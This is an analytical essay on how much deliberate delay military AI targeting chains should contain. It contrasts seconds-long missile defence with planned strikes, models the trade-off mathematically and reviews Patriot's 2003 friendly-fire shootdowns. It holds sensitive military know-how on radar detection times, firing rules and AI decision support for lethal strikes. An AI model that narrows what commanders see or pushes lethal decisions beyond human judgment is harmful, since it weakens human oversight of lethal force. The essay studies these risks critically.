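# Deliberate friction in military AI kill chains: when strikes should be slowed and when defence may run at machine speed

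## Kill chains, human control and deliberate friction

A kill chain is the series of steps by which an armed force finds a target, attacks it and checks the result. Armed forces have worked for decades to shorten it, and many now use artificial intelligence (AI) to search, sort and match information within it. Deliberate friction is a delay or check added to the chain so that a person can exercise judgment before a weapon fires. How much friction a force can accept varies greatly between engagements.

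Suppose a warship's radar detects a missile that has just come over the horizon, about 20 kilometres away, skimming the waves at twice the speed of sound. It will reach the ship in roughly half a minute. Before then, a person or a machine must decide that the object is a missile and not a friendly aircraft, choose an interceptor, and launch it early enough to meet the missile well short of the ship. If the crew spends the half-minute checking, the missile will hit the ship.

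Now suppose a staff on land is deciding whether to bomb an enemy headquarters tomorrow. The building will still be there the day after. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* gives an enemy higher headquarters as an example of a high-priority target that isn't urgent, and it allows planners 72 to 96 hours to build each day's schedule of air missions. A lawyer can read the file, an analyst can ask for new imagery, and the commander can ask how the enemy is likely to respond. Waiting another hour would do little harm, while a mistake could kill the wrong people or widen the war.

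The two cases differ in their time budget, the time between detection and the last moment at which a decision can still take effect. Based on that kind of contrast, Talbert (2026) proposed in *The Triage Trap* that machines should run fast where seconds decide survival, while planned strikes should stay slow enough for a commander to think. Understanding what this rule would change requires knowing where in the kill chain time is spent.

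### The six steps

Pressure to speed up the kill chain long predates the use of AI in it. The standard American list of steps grew out of a prediction by General Ronald Fogleman, then head of the US Air Force, who said in October 1996 that early in the next century it would become possible to "find, fix or track, and target" anything moving on the Earth's surface. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000) recounts how the phrase became a slogan and gained the verbs "engage" and "assess". During the 1999 Kosovo war the Air Force could sometimes complete the process in 12 minutes, and General John Jumper wanted to cut that to under ten.

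Air Force doctrine describes the six steps for dynamic targeting, meaning targets that turn up too late for the day's schedule. Targets that planners pick in advance go through deliberate targeting, which has the same substance and a longer clock. (The service revised the publication on 1 May 2026. The U.S. Air Force's *Doctrine Quarterly* (2026) lists new requirements on civilian harm among the changes, along with updates to dynamic targeting.)

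To *find* is to detect something that might be a target. Sensors collect far more data than analysts can review, so software reviews much of it. According to an opinion essay in The Cipher Brief, Ukraine's Avengers platform scans drone and camera feeds and can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, or more than one a minute.

To *fix* a potential target is to confirm what it is, exactly where it is, and how long it will stay vulnerable. At this stage, software combines pieces of data into an identity. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* describes an invented case based on technologies in military use. One program matches a phone to its registered owner, another translates his intercepted text message, and a third rates his likely membership of the enemy force at seven out of ten, which is exactly the threshold.

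To *track* is to keep the target under continuous watch. If the sensors lose it, the staff must fix it again, and possibly find it again. Computer vision can follow a person across several video streams by face, gait or movement.

To *target*, in this narrower sense, is to choose the effect and the weapon, check the plan against the law of war, the rules of engagement and the no-strike list, estimate the harm to bystanders, and get approval. This can be the longest step, according to the doctrine, and it includes most existing checks. The US military's main tool for it is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which is in use in every combatant command, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) describes an Army demonstration in which 20 people with Maven did targeting work that had taken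 2,000 people in 2003, though the comparison doesn't cover how many mistakes each group made.

To *engage* is to confirm once more that the target is hostile, send the order and fire. Software may steer the weapon through the last part of its flight, and in some defensive systems it also decides to shoot. To *assess* is to find out whether the attack worked. After the Kosovo war, experts had to visit the sites to tell destroyed vehicles from decoys. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* cites the 2026 war in Iran as evidence that AI now automates or advises on work before and after the shot.

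Benitez (2017) gives a timed example in *It's About Time*. At about 2 p.m. on 7 April 2003, somebody supposedly saw Saddam Hussein in a Baghdad neighbourhood. Commanders diverted a B-1 bomber at 2:48, and by 3:00 its bombs had left a large crater. American troops captured Saddam alive eight months later. Every step after "find" had been quick, and all of them relied on that sighting.

### In, on and out of the loop

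People who argue about autonomous weapons usually sort them by what the human does. With a human in the loop, the system may fire only after a person authorises that engagement. With a human on the loop, it may fire by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody authorises or supervises the shot, and nobody can intervene.

As The Cipher Brief describes it, Ukraine's Octopus interceptor drone is a human-on-the-loop system. It detects and destroys incoming Russian drones without anyone approving each intercept, under firing rules that people load beforehand to determine what it may engage, where and when. *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it* (Schogol, 2026) quotes a retired officer on the land mine, a crude example of a weapon with the human out of the loop. Once laid, a mine cannot tell friend from foe.

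The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons uses its own terms. Just Security roughly equates "semi-autonomous" with in the loop and "operator-supervised" with on the loop. The match is rough partly because the label depends on how a force chooses to use the machine. Anduril's Altius drone can run a whole mission by itself, and the company has marketed it as having an operator on the loop. But according to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive, the operator still has to approve each attack, which puts that person in the loop. In principle, an order could remove that requirement without any change to the drone.

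None of these labels was made for software that never fires anything. <br>

Decision-support systems such as Avengers and Maven find, rank or recommend targets, and people do the shooting with other equipment. A person always makes the decision, so the human is formally in the loop, but the software may have determined most of what that person knows. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target* describes how, with no autonomous weapon involved, the US military nearly boarded a Chinese commercial ship after an AI system led analysts to believe that it was carrying nuclear components to Iran.

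AI decision support also handles targets in large volumes. In a sworn declaration reported by Schogol, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said US forces used AI in the Iran campaign to send over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 targets within 96 hours, or about one target every three minutes. INSS's *The Pentagon's AI-First Doctrine* (2026) cites reports that the tools included Claude, Anthropic's large language model, for intelligence analysis and target identification. Decision support is less regulated than weapons. A CNN report on ABC17 News notes that the law holds commanders responsible for lethal decisions but sets no explicit limit on where in the kill chain they may use AI.

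### Two meanings of friction

Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian general whose *On War* appeared in 1832, used "friction" for everything that makes simple things difficult in war. He illustrated it with a traveller who expects an easy last stretch before nightfall but finds bad roads, hills and no fresh horses. Air Force doctrine uses the word for the same unwanted difficulties when it warns planners that good analysis does not abolish "uncertainty and friction".

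Talbert instead uses "friction" to mean an intentional slowing that leaves room for command judgment. A jammed radio and a rule that a second analyst must look at the imagery might each delay a strike by ten minutes, but only the second analyst's review can add to what the commander knows.

The two kinds do have a historical connection. National Defense University's *Losing the Loop* argues that friction traditionally forced pause, reflection and accountability, and that AI is wearing it away. When a target list needed 2,000 people, the sheer slowness of the work gave somebody a chance to object, without anyone having planned it that way. Software that removes the drudgery removes those chances too, and a force that wants them back has to put them in on purpose and defend the cost. (A slow process only gives people the chance to object, of course. It does not make them take it.)

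### Talbert's argument

Talbert is a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist who supports US Special Operations Command, writing in his own name. He holds that "some guardrails must relax", though not all, in missile defence or against drone swarms, where seconds determine survival. In deliberate or strategic strikes, "where escalation, attribution, and legality carry the highest stakes", he thinks bypassing judgment invites consequences far more dangerous than delay.

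Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict, whether or not anyone intended it. Attribution means establishing who carried out an attack, with enough confidence to act. Legality means whether the law of war allows the target to be attacked. A strike is strategic when its political effects, above all the risk of a wider war, outweigh its effects on the battlefield.

Talbert wants only "the right parts" of the kill chain to stay slow. He would add a few small checks there, such as keeping the person who finds a target separate from the person who authorises the strike. He concedes that "slow can be dead" in a war between major powers, that some of his checks would be impractical in a defence that lasts seconds, and that people under pressure may reduce a check to a meaningless formality.

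His essay argues from cases and experience, without measurements. The Cipher Brief's essay draws nearly the same rule from Ukraine, keeping a human in the loop for slow, high-stakes decisions and using supervised autonomy for high-volume defence. This agreement gives the rule some support, but both essays are opinion pieces.

### The triage trap and automation bias

Talbert's main worry about planned strikes is the "triage trap", his term for a workflow in which the software decides which options a commander sees. He distinguishes it from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite available evidence against it.

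People with automation bias give too little weight to available evidence that contradicts the system. Talbert's example is the Patriot air-defence crews of 2003, who trusted the system's threat classifications over conflicting human observations and contributed to the shooting down of two friendly aircraft. Similarly, the analyst in Airwars' invented case has three minutes to review the file, skips the remaining evidence and confirms the score.

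In the triage trap, the analyst does not see contrary evidence because the software has ranked it low. Talbert describes a training exercise in which an AI system was monitoring hotel surveillance cameras. A role-player left by a side exit with his head down and a simple disguise, and the software demoted that camera's feed in favour of more confident matches elsewhere. An analyst caught the man only because a later sensor cue prompted a manual rewind, which showed his uneven gait. The system had not malfunctioned, so without the cue nobody would have had a reason to check the footage.

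The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Training people to be sceptical may help against automation bias, but it doesn't give a commander alternatives when the system shows only one target and an approve button. Talbert therefore wants doctrine to specify when a system must show rival hypotheses, alternative targets or its own uncertainty, even if that takes longer. The temptation to reduce the human's role to a yes or no dates back to at least 2000, when Jumper imagined a program that would work out the best way to package and time a force, then ask the planner, "Do you want to do this or not?"

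But commanders never saw every option, because human staffs also filtered them, often by neglect. Joseph Votel, who led US Central Command from 2016 to 2019, told Schogol that his people left a lot of information "on the floor" because they had too few analysts. An AI filter that covers more material could easily give a commander more real options than an exhausted staff did. AI filtering should therefore be compared with human filtering, and Talbert's anecdote, in which a human caught what the software missed, doesn't show which loses more.

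### What would undermine the rule

Human approval of strikes may be a formality. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators that "AI is not making lethal decisions", and Global Security Review's *Why the "First AI War" is Still a Human Struggle* (2026) treats the idea that humans have left the loop as a misunderstanding. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports critics' concern at a Washington hearing in September 2026 that targeting may outrun people's ability to verify it. Both can be right, because a person may approve every strike and still have no basis for refusing one. The Iran rate of one target every three minutes does not show that each target got only three minutes of review. RUSI's *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (2026) describes Israeli databases that "bank" thousands of targets before a conflict,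 so somebody may have studied such a target at length months earlier, though the concern would then be whether anyone had checked it again.

Defence and attack may also be hard to separate cleanly. Talbert's rule considers both the time left and the political stakes, and it gives a clear answer when time is short and the stakes are modest, or when time is long and the stakes are grave. The Baghdad strike fits neither case, because its target was a head of state and the window was only minutes. Air Force doctrine treats an enemy leader leaving a compound as a typical fleeting target, so such cases are not exceptional. Defenders face a similar problem when a radar contact could be a missile or an airliner.

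An opponent may not wait, however. Retired Lieutenant General Ross Coffman told Schogol that China, Russia, North Korea and Iran aim to replace humans with AI in such decisions, though the article offers little other evidence. This belief is already affecting US policy. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes an April 2026 revision of US joint targeting doctrine that foresees AI initiating actions while humans monitor. It also says that the speed of future war and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. But the reported text covers targeting in general and makes no exception for the planned strikes that Talbert would keep slow.

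## The cost of waiting and the cost of error

Whether planned strikes deserve such an exception depends on how many mistakes a delay would prevent and what would be lost by waiting. Talbert argues this in words, but a small model makes the comparison easier to check.

Suppose a ship's crew or a targeting staff can attack now or wait for a time $t$. Let $e(t)$ be the chance that they attack wrongly if they decide after waiting that long. Let $m(t)$ be the chance that the delay lets the threat through or lets the target escape. $C_{wrong}$ is the cost of a wrongful attack, and $C_{missed}$ is the cost of a missed threat or target. Waiting is worth it when

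$$\big(e(0) - e(t)\big) \times C_{wrong} \; > \; \big(m(t) - m(0)\big) \times C_{missed}$$

The left side is the expected harm that waiting prevents, and the right side is the expected harm it causes. Harm can be measured in any unit, as long as both sides use the same one.

### How much time a ship has

On a ship, geometry largely determines how fast $m$ rises. The Earth's curve hides a low-flying missile until it is fairly close. An antenna at height $h$ has its horizon at a distance of about $\sqrt{2Rh}$, where $R$ is the Earth's radius. The atmosphere bends radar waves slightly downwards, and engineers allow for this by using 4/3 of the true radius, as RF Cafe's *Radar Horizon / Line of Sight* explains. With distance in kilometres and height in metres, the formula becomes $4.12\sqrt{h}$. The missile has a horizon of its own, so the greatest distance at which the radar can detect it is

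$$d \approx 4.12 \times \big(\sqrt{h_1} + \sqrt{h_2}\big)$$

RF Essentials calculates a radar horizon of 31.8 km for an antenna 30 metres high and a missile flying at 5 metres. Lowering the antenna to 20 metres reduces the horizon to about 27.6 km. A missile covers the shorter distance in 92 seconds at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, or in 31 seconds at 900 metres per second.

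The crew can't use all of those seconds, because the interceptor needs time to fly out. Suppose it also travels at 900 metres per second, straight at the missile, and ignore the moment it needs to accelerate. It then meets the missile at these distances from the ship:

| Launch after detection | Missile at 900 m/s | Missile at 300 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 9.3 km | 18.5 km |
| 20 seconds | 4.8 km | 16.2 km |
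| 30 seconds | 0.3 km | 14.0 km |

Against the faster missile, each second of delay brings the intercept 450 metres closer to the ship. After an intercept at 300 metres, the wreckage may still hit the ship. Ousborne's *Ship Self-Defense Against Air Threats*, a 1993 paper from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, warned of this danger when slow interceptors and long reaction times combine with short detection ranges. If the crew wants the intercept at least 2 km away (an illustrative figure), it has about 26 seconds against the fast missile and 83 against the slow one.

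Delay also leaves less time for a second shot. A crew that launches 10 seconds after detection learns at about 20 seconds whether the interceptor worked. If it missed and the crew reacts in two seconds, a second interceptor can still meet the missile 3.8 km out. If the crew first launched at 20 seconds, the second intercept would come at 1.5 km. So $m$ starts rising well before the last possible launch.

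A crew can have much less time to respond than the horizon distance implies. Anderson (1993), in *Radar Detection of Low-Altitude Targets in a Maritime Environment*, modelled how a radar about 25 metres above the sea would detect a small target at 5 metres. In a standard atmosphere, this hypothetical radar detected the target at 13.5 km, less than half the horizon distance. In some conditions, a layer of humid air just above the sea, called an evaporation duct, cut that to 7.5 km. A missile at 900 metres per second covers 7.5 km in about eight seconds, so a crew that needed ten seconds to launch would be too late. A better radar would detect the target farther away, and ducts sometimes extend detection beyond the horizon, but a crew can't rely on favourable weather.

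Officers who fought in the Red Sea describe similarly short decision times. In a CBS *60 Minutes* broadcast of February 2024, Vice Admiral Brad Cooper said that a destroyer captain has about 9 to 15 seconds to decide whether to shoot down an incoming Houthi ballistic missile. The captain of the USS Mason added that his crew can detect such missiles one to two minutes out, according to Rev's transcript, *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks Transcript*. Ballistic missiles come down from high altitude, so the horizon limits detection less. But the captain still has only a fraction of the warning time to decide, presumably because the crew must first track the missile and the interceptor needs time to reach it. The broadcast also mentions a destroyer that fired its last-resort gun at a cruise missile a mile away. At 300 metres per second, that missile would have been about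 five seconds from the ship.

A navy can gain time by deciding faster or by trying to detect the missile sooner. *Defense Acquisitions* (2000), a report by the US Congress's auditors, the GAO, describes additional reaction time as the key to defeating future cruise missiles and calls for both earlier detection and faster processing. By the horizon formula, a radar on an aircraft at 3,000 metres could detect the same sea-skimming missile at up to 235 km, a distance the missile would need more than four minutes to cover even at 900 metres per second. This assumes that the radar can pick a small missile out of the clutter and that the ship can use the radar's data. The time available still depends partly on what a navy has bought, so a force that says it has no time for human judgment may have been able to buy equipment that would have provided it.

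### Putting numbers into the inequality

The next table applies the inequality to three cases. Every number in it is invented, and the costs are in arbitrary units.

| | Fast missile, ship at war | Enemy headquarters, fixed building | Unknown contact near an air route, peacetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra wait | 10 seconds | 1 day | 10 seconds |
| Chance of attacking wrongly, $e$ | 2% → 1% | 5% → 2% | 40% → 10% |
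| Chance of missing through delay, $m$ | 10% → 40% | 1% → 2% | 6% → 24% |
| $C_{wrong}$ | 100 | 100 | 300 |
| $C_{missed}$ | 100 | 10 | 100 |
| Harm that waiting prevents | 1 | 3 | 90 |
| Harm that waiting causes | 30 | 0.1 | 18 |

The ship at war should fire and the staff should wait, in line with Talbert's rule. The answers differ mainly because the headquarters stays put, so $m$ barely changes. Losing a ship is also worse than leaving a headquarters standing for another day (missiles killed 37 sailors on the USS Stark in 1987), but waiting would still be better by 3 to 1 even if missing the headquarters also counted as a loss of 100.

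Under the model, even a defender with seconds left should sometimes wait. The crew should wait ten seconds when the contact is near the air route, though not in the case of the warship at war, where the delay is the same. Near the air route, the crew is much less sure what it is looking at, the contact may be an airliner full of people, and ten seconds removes most of the doubt. The result depends heavily on how much doubt the delay removes. If it cut the chance of error only from 40% to 35%, waiting would prevent 15 units of harm and cause 18, so the crew should fire.

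Some missiles leave more time. Against one flying at 300 metres per second, waiting ten more seconds moves the intercept from 18.5 km away to 16.2 km, which might raise $m$ by one percentage point instead of thirty. The harms on the two sides would then be equal. Seven of the ten anti-ship missiles that GAO listed in 2000 were subsonic throughout their flight. Newer ones may well be faster, but "missile defence" is too broad a category to determine how long a crew can spend checking.

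Talbert wants to protect judgment where the consequences are irreversible, which in the model means a high $C_{wrong}$. Another opinion essay in The Cipher Brief draws the same distinction, contrasting letting software patch a flaw in an isolated system with letting it choose targets for lethal strikes. The distinction seems right, but irreversibility alone can't determine whether a crew should wait, because the loss of a ship is irreversible too.

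### Gathering evidence until it suffices

The inequality compares attacking now with waiting for a fixed time. In practice, a crew can review information as it arrives and stop waiting once it knows enough. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the theory of such sequential tests in the 1940s, originally for quality control in manufacturing. For example, an inspector who draws items from a very bad batch shouldn't have to finish a sample of 500 before rejecting it.

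Take two hypotheses, that a contact is a missile and that it is an airliner. For each new observation, the crew asks how many times more probable that observation would be if the contact were a missile. It multiplies the answers together. If the running product rises above an upper threshold, the crew treats the contact as a missile; if it falls below a lower threshold, the crew treats it as an airliner; in between, it keeps looking. Let $\alpha$ be the acceptable chance of firing at an airliner and $\beta$ the acceptable chance of holding fire on a missile. The thresholds are then roughly

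$$\text{upper} = \frac{1-\beta}{\alpha}, \qquad \text{lower} = \frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}$$

With $\alpha$ at 1% and $\beta$ at 5%, the upper threshold is 95 and the lower one about 1/20. Suppose the contact does not answer an identification signal, and that silence is four times as probable from a missile as from an airliner, whose equipment sometimes fails. The product is 4, so the crew keeps looking. The radar then measures a speed of 900 metres per second. If that reading is 25 times as probable from a missile, allowing for faulty tracks, the product rises to 100 and the crew can stop. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that no other test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average.

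Wald's original test has no deadline and takes the error rates as given. The two costs can set the thresholds instead. If a crew must decide this instant, and its interceptor is sure to work, it should fire when the odds that the contact is a missile exceed $C_{wrong}/C_{missed}$. If shooting down an airliner has a cost of 300 and a hit on the ship has a cost of 100, those odds are 3 to 1. If there is time for another look at little added risk, the crew should require stronger evidence either to fire or to dismiss the contact for good. The two thresholds therefore start far apart and converge on 3 to 1 as the deadline approaches.

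Suppose the crew began with even odds and has seen only the unanswered signal, so the odds are now 4 to 1 that the contact is hostile. By this reasoning, the crew should look again if it has 20 seconds left, but if it has no time left it should fire and accept a one-in-five chance of shooting down an airliner. Anyone who finds that unacceptable is probably valuing the loss of the airliner at well above 300, or doubting the initial even odds, which depend on how often such contacts turn out to be harmless.

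Delaying a strike on a fixed building to take another look usually does little harm, so the staff should keep looking until the evidence is very strong. A rule that holds every strike for one hour would be a poor substitute, because it would delay clear cases needlessly and allow some unclear ones too soon. But a fixed delay has the practical advantage that staff under pressure can't cut it short by convincing themselves that the evidence is strong enough.

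### When delay buys nothing

Waiting lowers $e$ only if new information arrives, such as another satellite pass, or somebody uses the time to examine information already available, such as an unread part of the file. Otherwise the left side of the inequality is zero, and any rise in $m$ makes waiting a mistake.

Hill and Gerras, who teach at the US Army War College, quote a user of Lavender, software that reportedly selected bombing targets for Israel in Gaza. The user spent about 20 seconds on each target and claimed to have "zero added value as a human". If that account is accurate, each review took about 20 seconds and prevented no errors. The Cipher Brief's second essay calls this kind of review the worst of both options, because the force accepts human slowness without getting the safety meant to justify it. The same essay notes that a quick sanity check can catch obvious errors, including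 some that software is bad at recognising. So even a short review can lower $e$ a little if the reviewer is looking for such errors.

Adding reviewers has a similar limit. Multiplying the evidence from each observation, as in Wald's test, is valid only when each one adds information that the earlier ones did not contain. If a second analyst looks at the same blurred image after seeing the first analyst's verdict, their agreement would make the staff much more confident but add little evidence, far less than an image from a different sensor would.

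Waiting can even raise the chance of error. Hill and Gerras argue that in a fast war fought with masses of unmanned sensors and weapons, human delays compound because each late decision leaves later ones relying on more outdated information. They suggest that a delayed decision may be worse than a bad one. They reason from how people behave under overload and offer no measurements of combat performance, and their argument is weaker when the target is a fixed building. But information about a building can also become outdated. A building that housed a headquarters on Monday may shelter displaced families by Thursday, so a staff that waits three days needs to look again just before the strike, because attacking on Monday's evidence would make $e$ worse.

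The most useful time for defenders to think may be before there is anything to shoot at. Ousborne recommended that crews shape the weapon system's behaviour beforehand through doctrine, because they could not expect to react to each threat as it appeared. People can argue about firing rules for weeks while no missile is in the air and $m$ stays flat, but they have to write those rules without the most important evidence, which is what the radar shows on the day.

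### What the numbers leave out

Missing data only partly explains why people disagree about the costs. CBS News reports in its written account of the Red Sea broadcast that the Navy sometimes fired interceptors costing as much as $4 million at drones that could cost about $10,000. The captain of the USS Mason replied that he couldn't put a price on his sailors' safety. His answer is understandable, but he has a limited number of interceptors, and one fired at a cheap drone is unavailable for the next missile. A navy therefore puts an implicit price on safety whenever it decides what to shoot at, even if it refuses to state one.

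The cost of escalation is even harder to estimate, because it combines a tiny probability with an enormous loss. Suppose a wrongful strike costs 100 units directly and might also start a war costing a million units. If the chance of war is 1 in 10,000, the expected cost of the strike doubles to 200. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, the expected cost is 1,100. Nobody can measure such a probability well enough to choose between those figures, so anyone who wants a particular answer can get it by adjusting the estimate. The risk of escalation is also not always a reason to wait, since losing a warship might widen a war too.

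For strategic strikes, "wrongly" must also cover a bomb that lawfully hits the right headquarters but may still be a mistake because of how the enemy responds. Talbert worries that AI recommendations will lead to strikes that a commander might otherwise have skipped. More imagery of the building would not prevent that kind of error, so someone has to take the time to ask whether to attack at all.

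The probabilities are also poorly known, even for ship defence, where engineers have studied them for decades. GAO found in 2000 that the Navy's models assumed perfect weather, uninterrupted equipment and perfect crew performance. The Pentagon's test office (DOT&E) reported in *Air Warfare (AW) Ship Self-Defense Enterprise* for fiscal year 2022 that the Navy had not finished the tests in a 2008 plan. In 2026 GAO was still asking the Navy to decide whether to maintain the capability that its self-defence test ship provides. If the Navy does not know how well its ships can stop missiles under good conditions, it can hardly know how much a ten-second delay would add to the risk in battle. The chance of a wrongful attack is probably harder to estimate, because a force may never learn that it hit the wrong target.

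An opponent will also try to change the probabilities. Ousborne expected cheap jammers that record and replay radar signals to delay detection, and missiles timed to arrive together, which would divide a crew's few seconds among several threats. On land, Talbert cites open-source accounts of Chinese exercises in the Gobi Desert in which decoy artillery and misleading movements drew one side's strikes away from the real weapons; that side lost about half its force. Wald's test assumes that the observer knows how probable each observation is under each hypothesis. That assumption fails against a good decoy, and repeated looks with the same sensor only make the staff more confident in the wrong answer. Extra time helps only if the staff uses it to look for something the decoy's builders did not imitate, and it gives the opponent just as long to improve the decoy.

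## Missile defence: how automatic fire works and how it has gone wrong

For decades, armed forces have written firing rules in advance so that a weapon can apply them within seconds while a crew watches and can stop it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists the US Navy's Aegis, the US Army's Patriot and the Phalanx gun among the systems that can select and engage targets by themselves under defined conditions. Their long service records include the shooting down of friendly aircraft and, in 1988, an airliner full of people.

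### From radar echo to launch

Aegis connects a warship's radar, computers and long-range missiles. Patriot does much the same for a mobile land battery that protects troops, bases and cities. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), found that the two systems follow almost the same steps in an engagement.

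A single radar echo could be a wave or a flock of birds, so the computer joins successive echoes into a track with a position, height, speed and course. Aegis crews can also switch on a rule that removes tracks from the display when those tracks match known kinds of false return, such as weather. This reduces clutter, but it also means that software determines what the crew sees. Talbert has the same concern about planned strikes.

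Next, an operator or the software classifies the track as friend, unknown or hostile. The software can use the track's location and speed, any radio or radar emissions, and its response to Identification Friend or Foe (IFF). In IFF, the defender transmits a coded radio question and a friendly aircraft's equipment replies automatically. A correct reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of a reply is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because a neutral aircraft may not have the right codes and a friendly one may have a failed power supply.

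The system then compares the track with its pre-set firing rules. In simplified form (the symbol $\wedge$ means "and"), a fully automatic engagement requires

$$\text{in the zone} \;\wedge\; \text{fits a threat profile} \;\wedge\; \text{no friendly reply} \;\wedge\; \text{no human veto}$$

An aircraft is safe as long as any one of these conditions is false. If its IFF fails, the "no friendly reply" condition stays true and the aircraft loses one of its protections, possibly without anyone noticing. Its safety then depends on the zone, the profile and the crew.

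Patriot and Aegis both let people choose how much of an engagement runs automatically. In Patriot's semi-automatic mode, the software identifies and ranks the threats, and a person fires at each one (a human in the loop). In its automatic mode, the battery fires at anything that meets the set parameters unless a person halts it (a human on the loop). Aegis has equivalent settings called Auto SM and Auto-Special. How useful the power to halt firing is depends on how many seconds remain after the software classifies the track, which may be few against a fast sea-skimming missile.

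Other defences have even less time to react. Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that a ship uses against missiles that have got past all other defences, usually within the last two kilometres or so. Trophy, an Israeli system for tanks, detects an incoming rocket or anti-tank missile and fires a burst of small projectiles at it. A rocket-propelled grenade fired from 100 metres away at 300 metres per second arrives in a third of a second, so the only human decision is whether to have Trophy on, for example when friendly infantry are walking beside the tank.

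Iron Dome, which Israel uses against short-range rockets, has more time. People in Israel get about 15 to 90 seconds of warning, depending on how far they live from the launcher. Iron Dome's software also predicts where each rocket will land, so the system can hold fire if one is heading for an empty field. Judging what a rocket will hit is easier for a machine than identifying an incoming object, because the rocket's path can be calculated mostly from physics.

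### What people decide beforehand

Automatic fire requires people to make several decisions earlier. They must draw the zones in which the rules apply, write the threat profiles (such as a range of speeds, heights and courses) and decide when to turn automatic mode on. A higher headquarters sets the weapons control status, a standing order that determines how sure a crew must be of a target's identity before firing. Under "weapons free", crews may fire at anything they have not identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight", they may fire only at what they have identified as hostile, and under "weapons hold" only in self-defence or on a direct order.

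When headquarters changes the weapons control status from tight to free, every unknown contact becomes a permissible target. In the sequential test described earlier, this lowers the threshold for firing in every later engagement.

An essay in War on the Rocks describes automated air defence as firing only within a narrow envelope, at targets that match parameters a person set in advance. The envelope is meant to be narrow, but nothing guarantees it. Someone who sets the parameters months earlier, for every war in which the weapon might be used, has good reason to make them broad, because an incoming missile that doesn't match them could kill the crew.

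In automatic mode, nobody decides whether a particular object is the kind of target the profile was meant to cover. A crew might notice that an apparent missile is on the usual route to a friendly airfield, but the rule includes that fact only if somebody thought to add it. The crew can still veto the launch if they have the information and the time, and believe they are supposed to doubt the machine.

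### Patriot in Iraq, 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Patriot batteries' main job was to stop ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, they engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The panel counted eight certain successes and one probable success, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths.

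The batteries, which had no assigned mission against aircraft, also shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three aircrew. They could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. The limit on their mission did not protect the two aircraft, because the software classified one as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile.

The first was a Royal Air Force Tornado, returning to its base in Kuwait late on 22 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. As the Tornado began its descent, a symbol on the Patriot crew's screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile was coming straight at them. The crew interrogated the track by IFF and got no answer. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in accordance with their rules of engagement.

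The board of inquiry found failures in almost every protection the Tornado should have had. The battery's threat profile covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, and the board thought it should have been much narrower and based on what Iraq had. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a loss of power that did not trigger a cockpit warning. The battery could check for the encrypted IFF code but had not loaded the simpler code that all coalition aircraft used (though the Tornado's IFF might not have answered that either without power). The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery, and its crew had little information about what else was in the sky.

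The board also concluded that the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because its flight path was changing. A short delay would therefore probably have saved two lives. Waiting would have been dangerous if the aircraft had been a missile, but the crew had a minute. They had, however, learned to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system".

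Talbert says the crews discounted contradictory human observations, but neither the British summary nor the Defense Science Board's mentions any. In the Tornado case, the crew had almost no evidence to weigh against the symbol on the screen, and the one check they could make, IFF, seemed to confirm it. Scepticism would have helped only if it had made them wait or call someone with a better view.

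Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* argues that automation and its speed were probably enough by themselves to cause the loss of the Tornado, though other systems might have prevented it. The inquiry does not support "by themselves", because by its account a working encrypted IFF reply from the Tornado would have prevented both the classification and the shot. A fairer reading is that the automation was dangerous whenever IFF failed, and the coalition knew that IFF often failed. The Defense Science Board wrote that poor IFF performance had shown up in many exercises, and that it remained puzzled why nobody had fixed the problem.

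The second aircraft, a US Navy F/A-18, was lost on 2 April, after the Army had introduced measures meant to put people in control, Breaking Defense recounts. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes on autonomous weapons, describes the sequence in his 2018 book *Army of None*. Batteries were keeping their launchers on standby so that they could not fire without a deliberate step. When a ballistic missile appeared to be approaching, a commander ordered the launchers made ready, intending to decide afterwards whether to fire. The system was still in automatic mode, so it fired at once.

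In a third incident, a US fighter pilot attacked a Patriot radar. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* says the battery had mistakenly tracked the aircraft. The Defense Science Board records that the pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one.

The panel thought the crews and software were prepared for a heavy missile attack, which would suit automatic operation. But in 30 days the batteries faced nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The crew in the earlier sequential test began with even odds that a contact was a missile. If the starting odds are instead 9 to 41,000, the evidence that favoured a missile by 100 to 1 leaves odds of about 1 to 46, or a 2% chance that the contact is a missile. A crew that wanted 3-to-1 odds before firing would need evidence nearly 14,000 times more probable from a missile than from a friendly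 aircraft.

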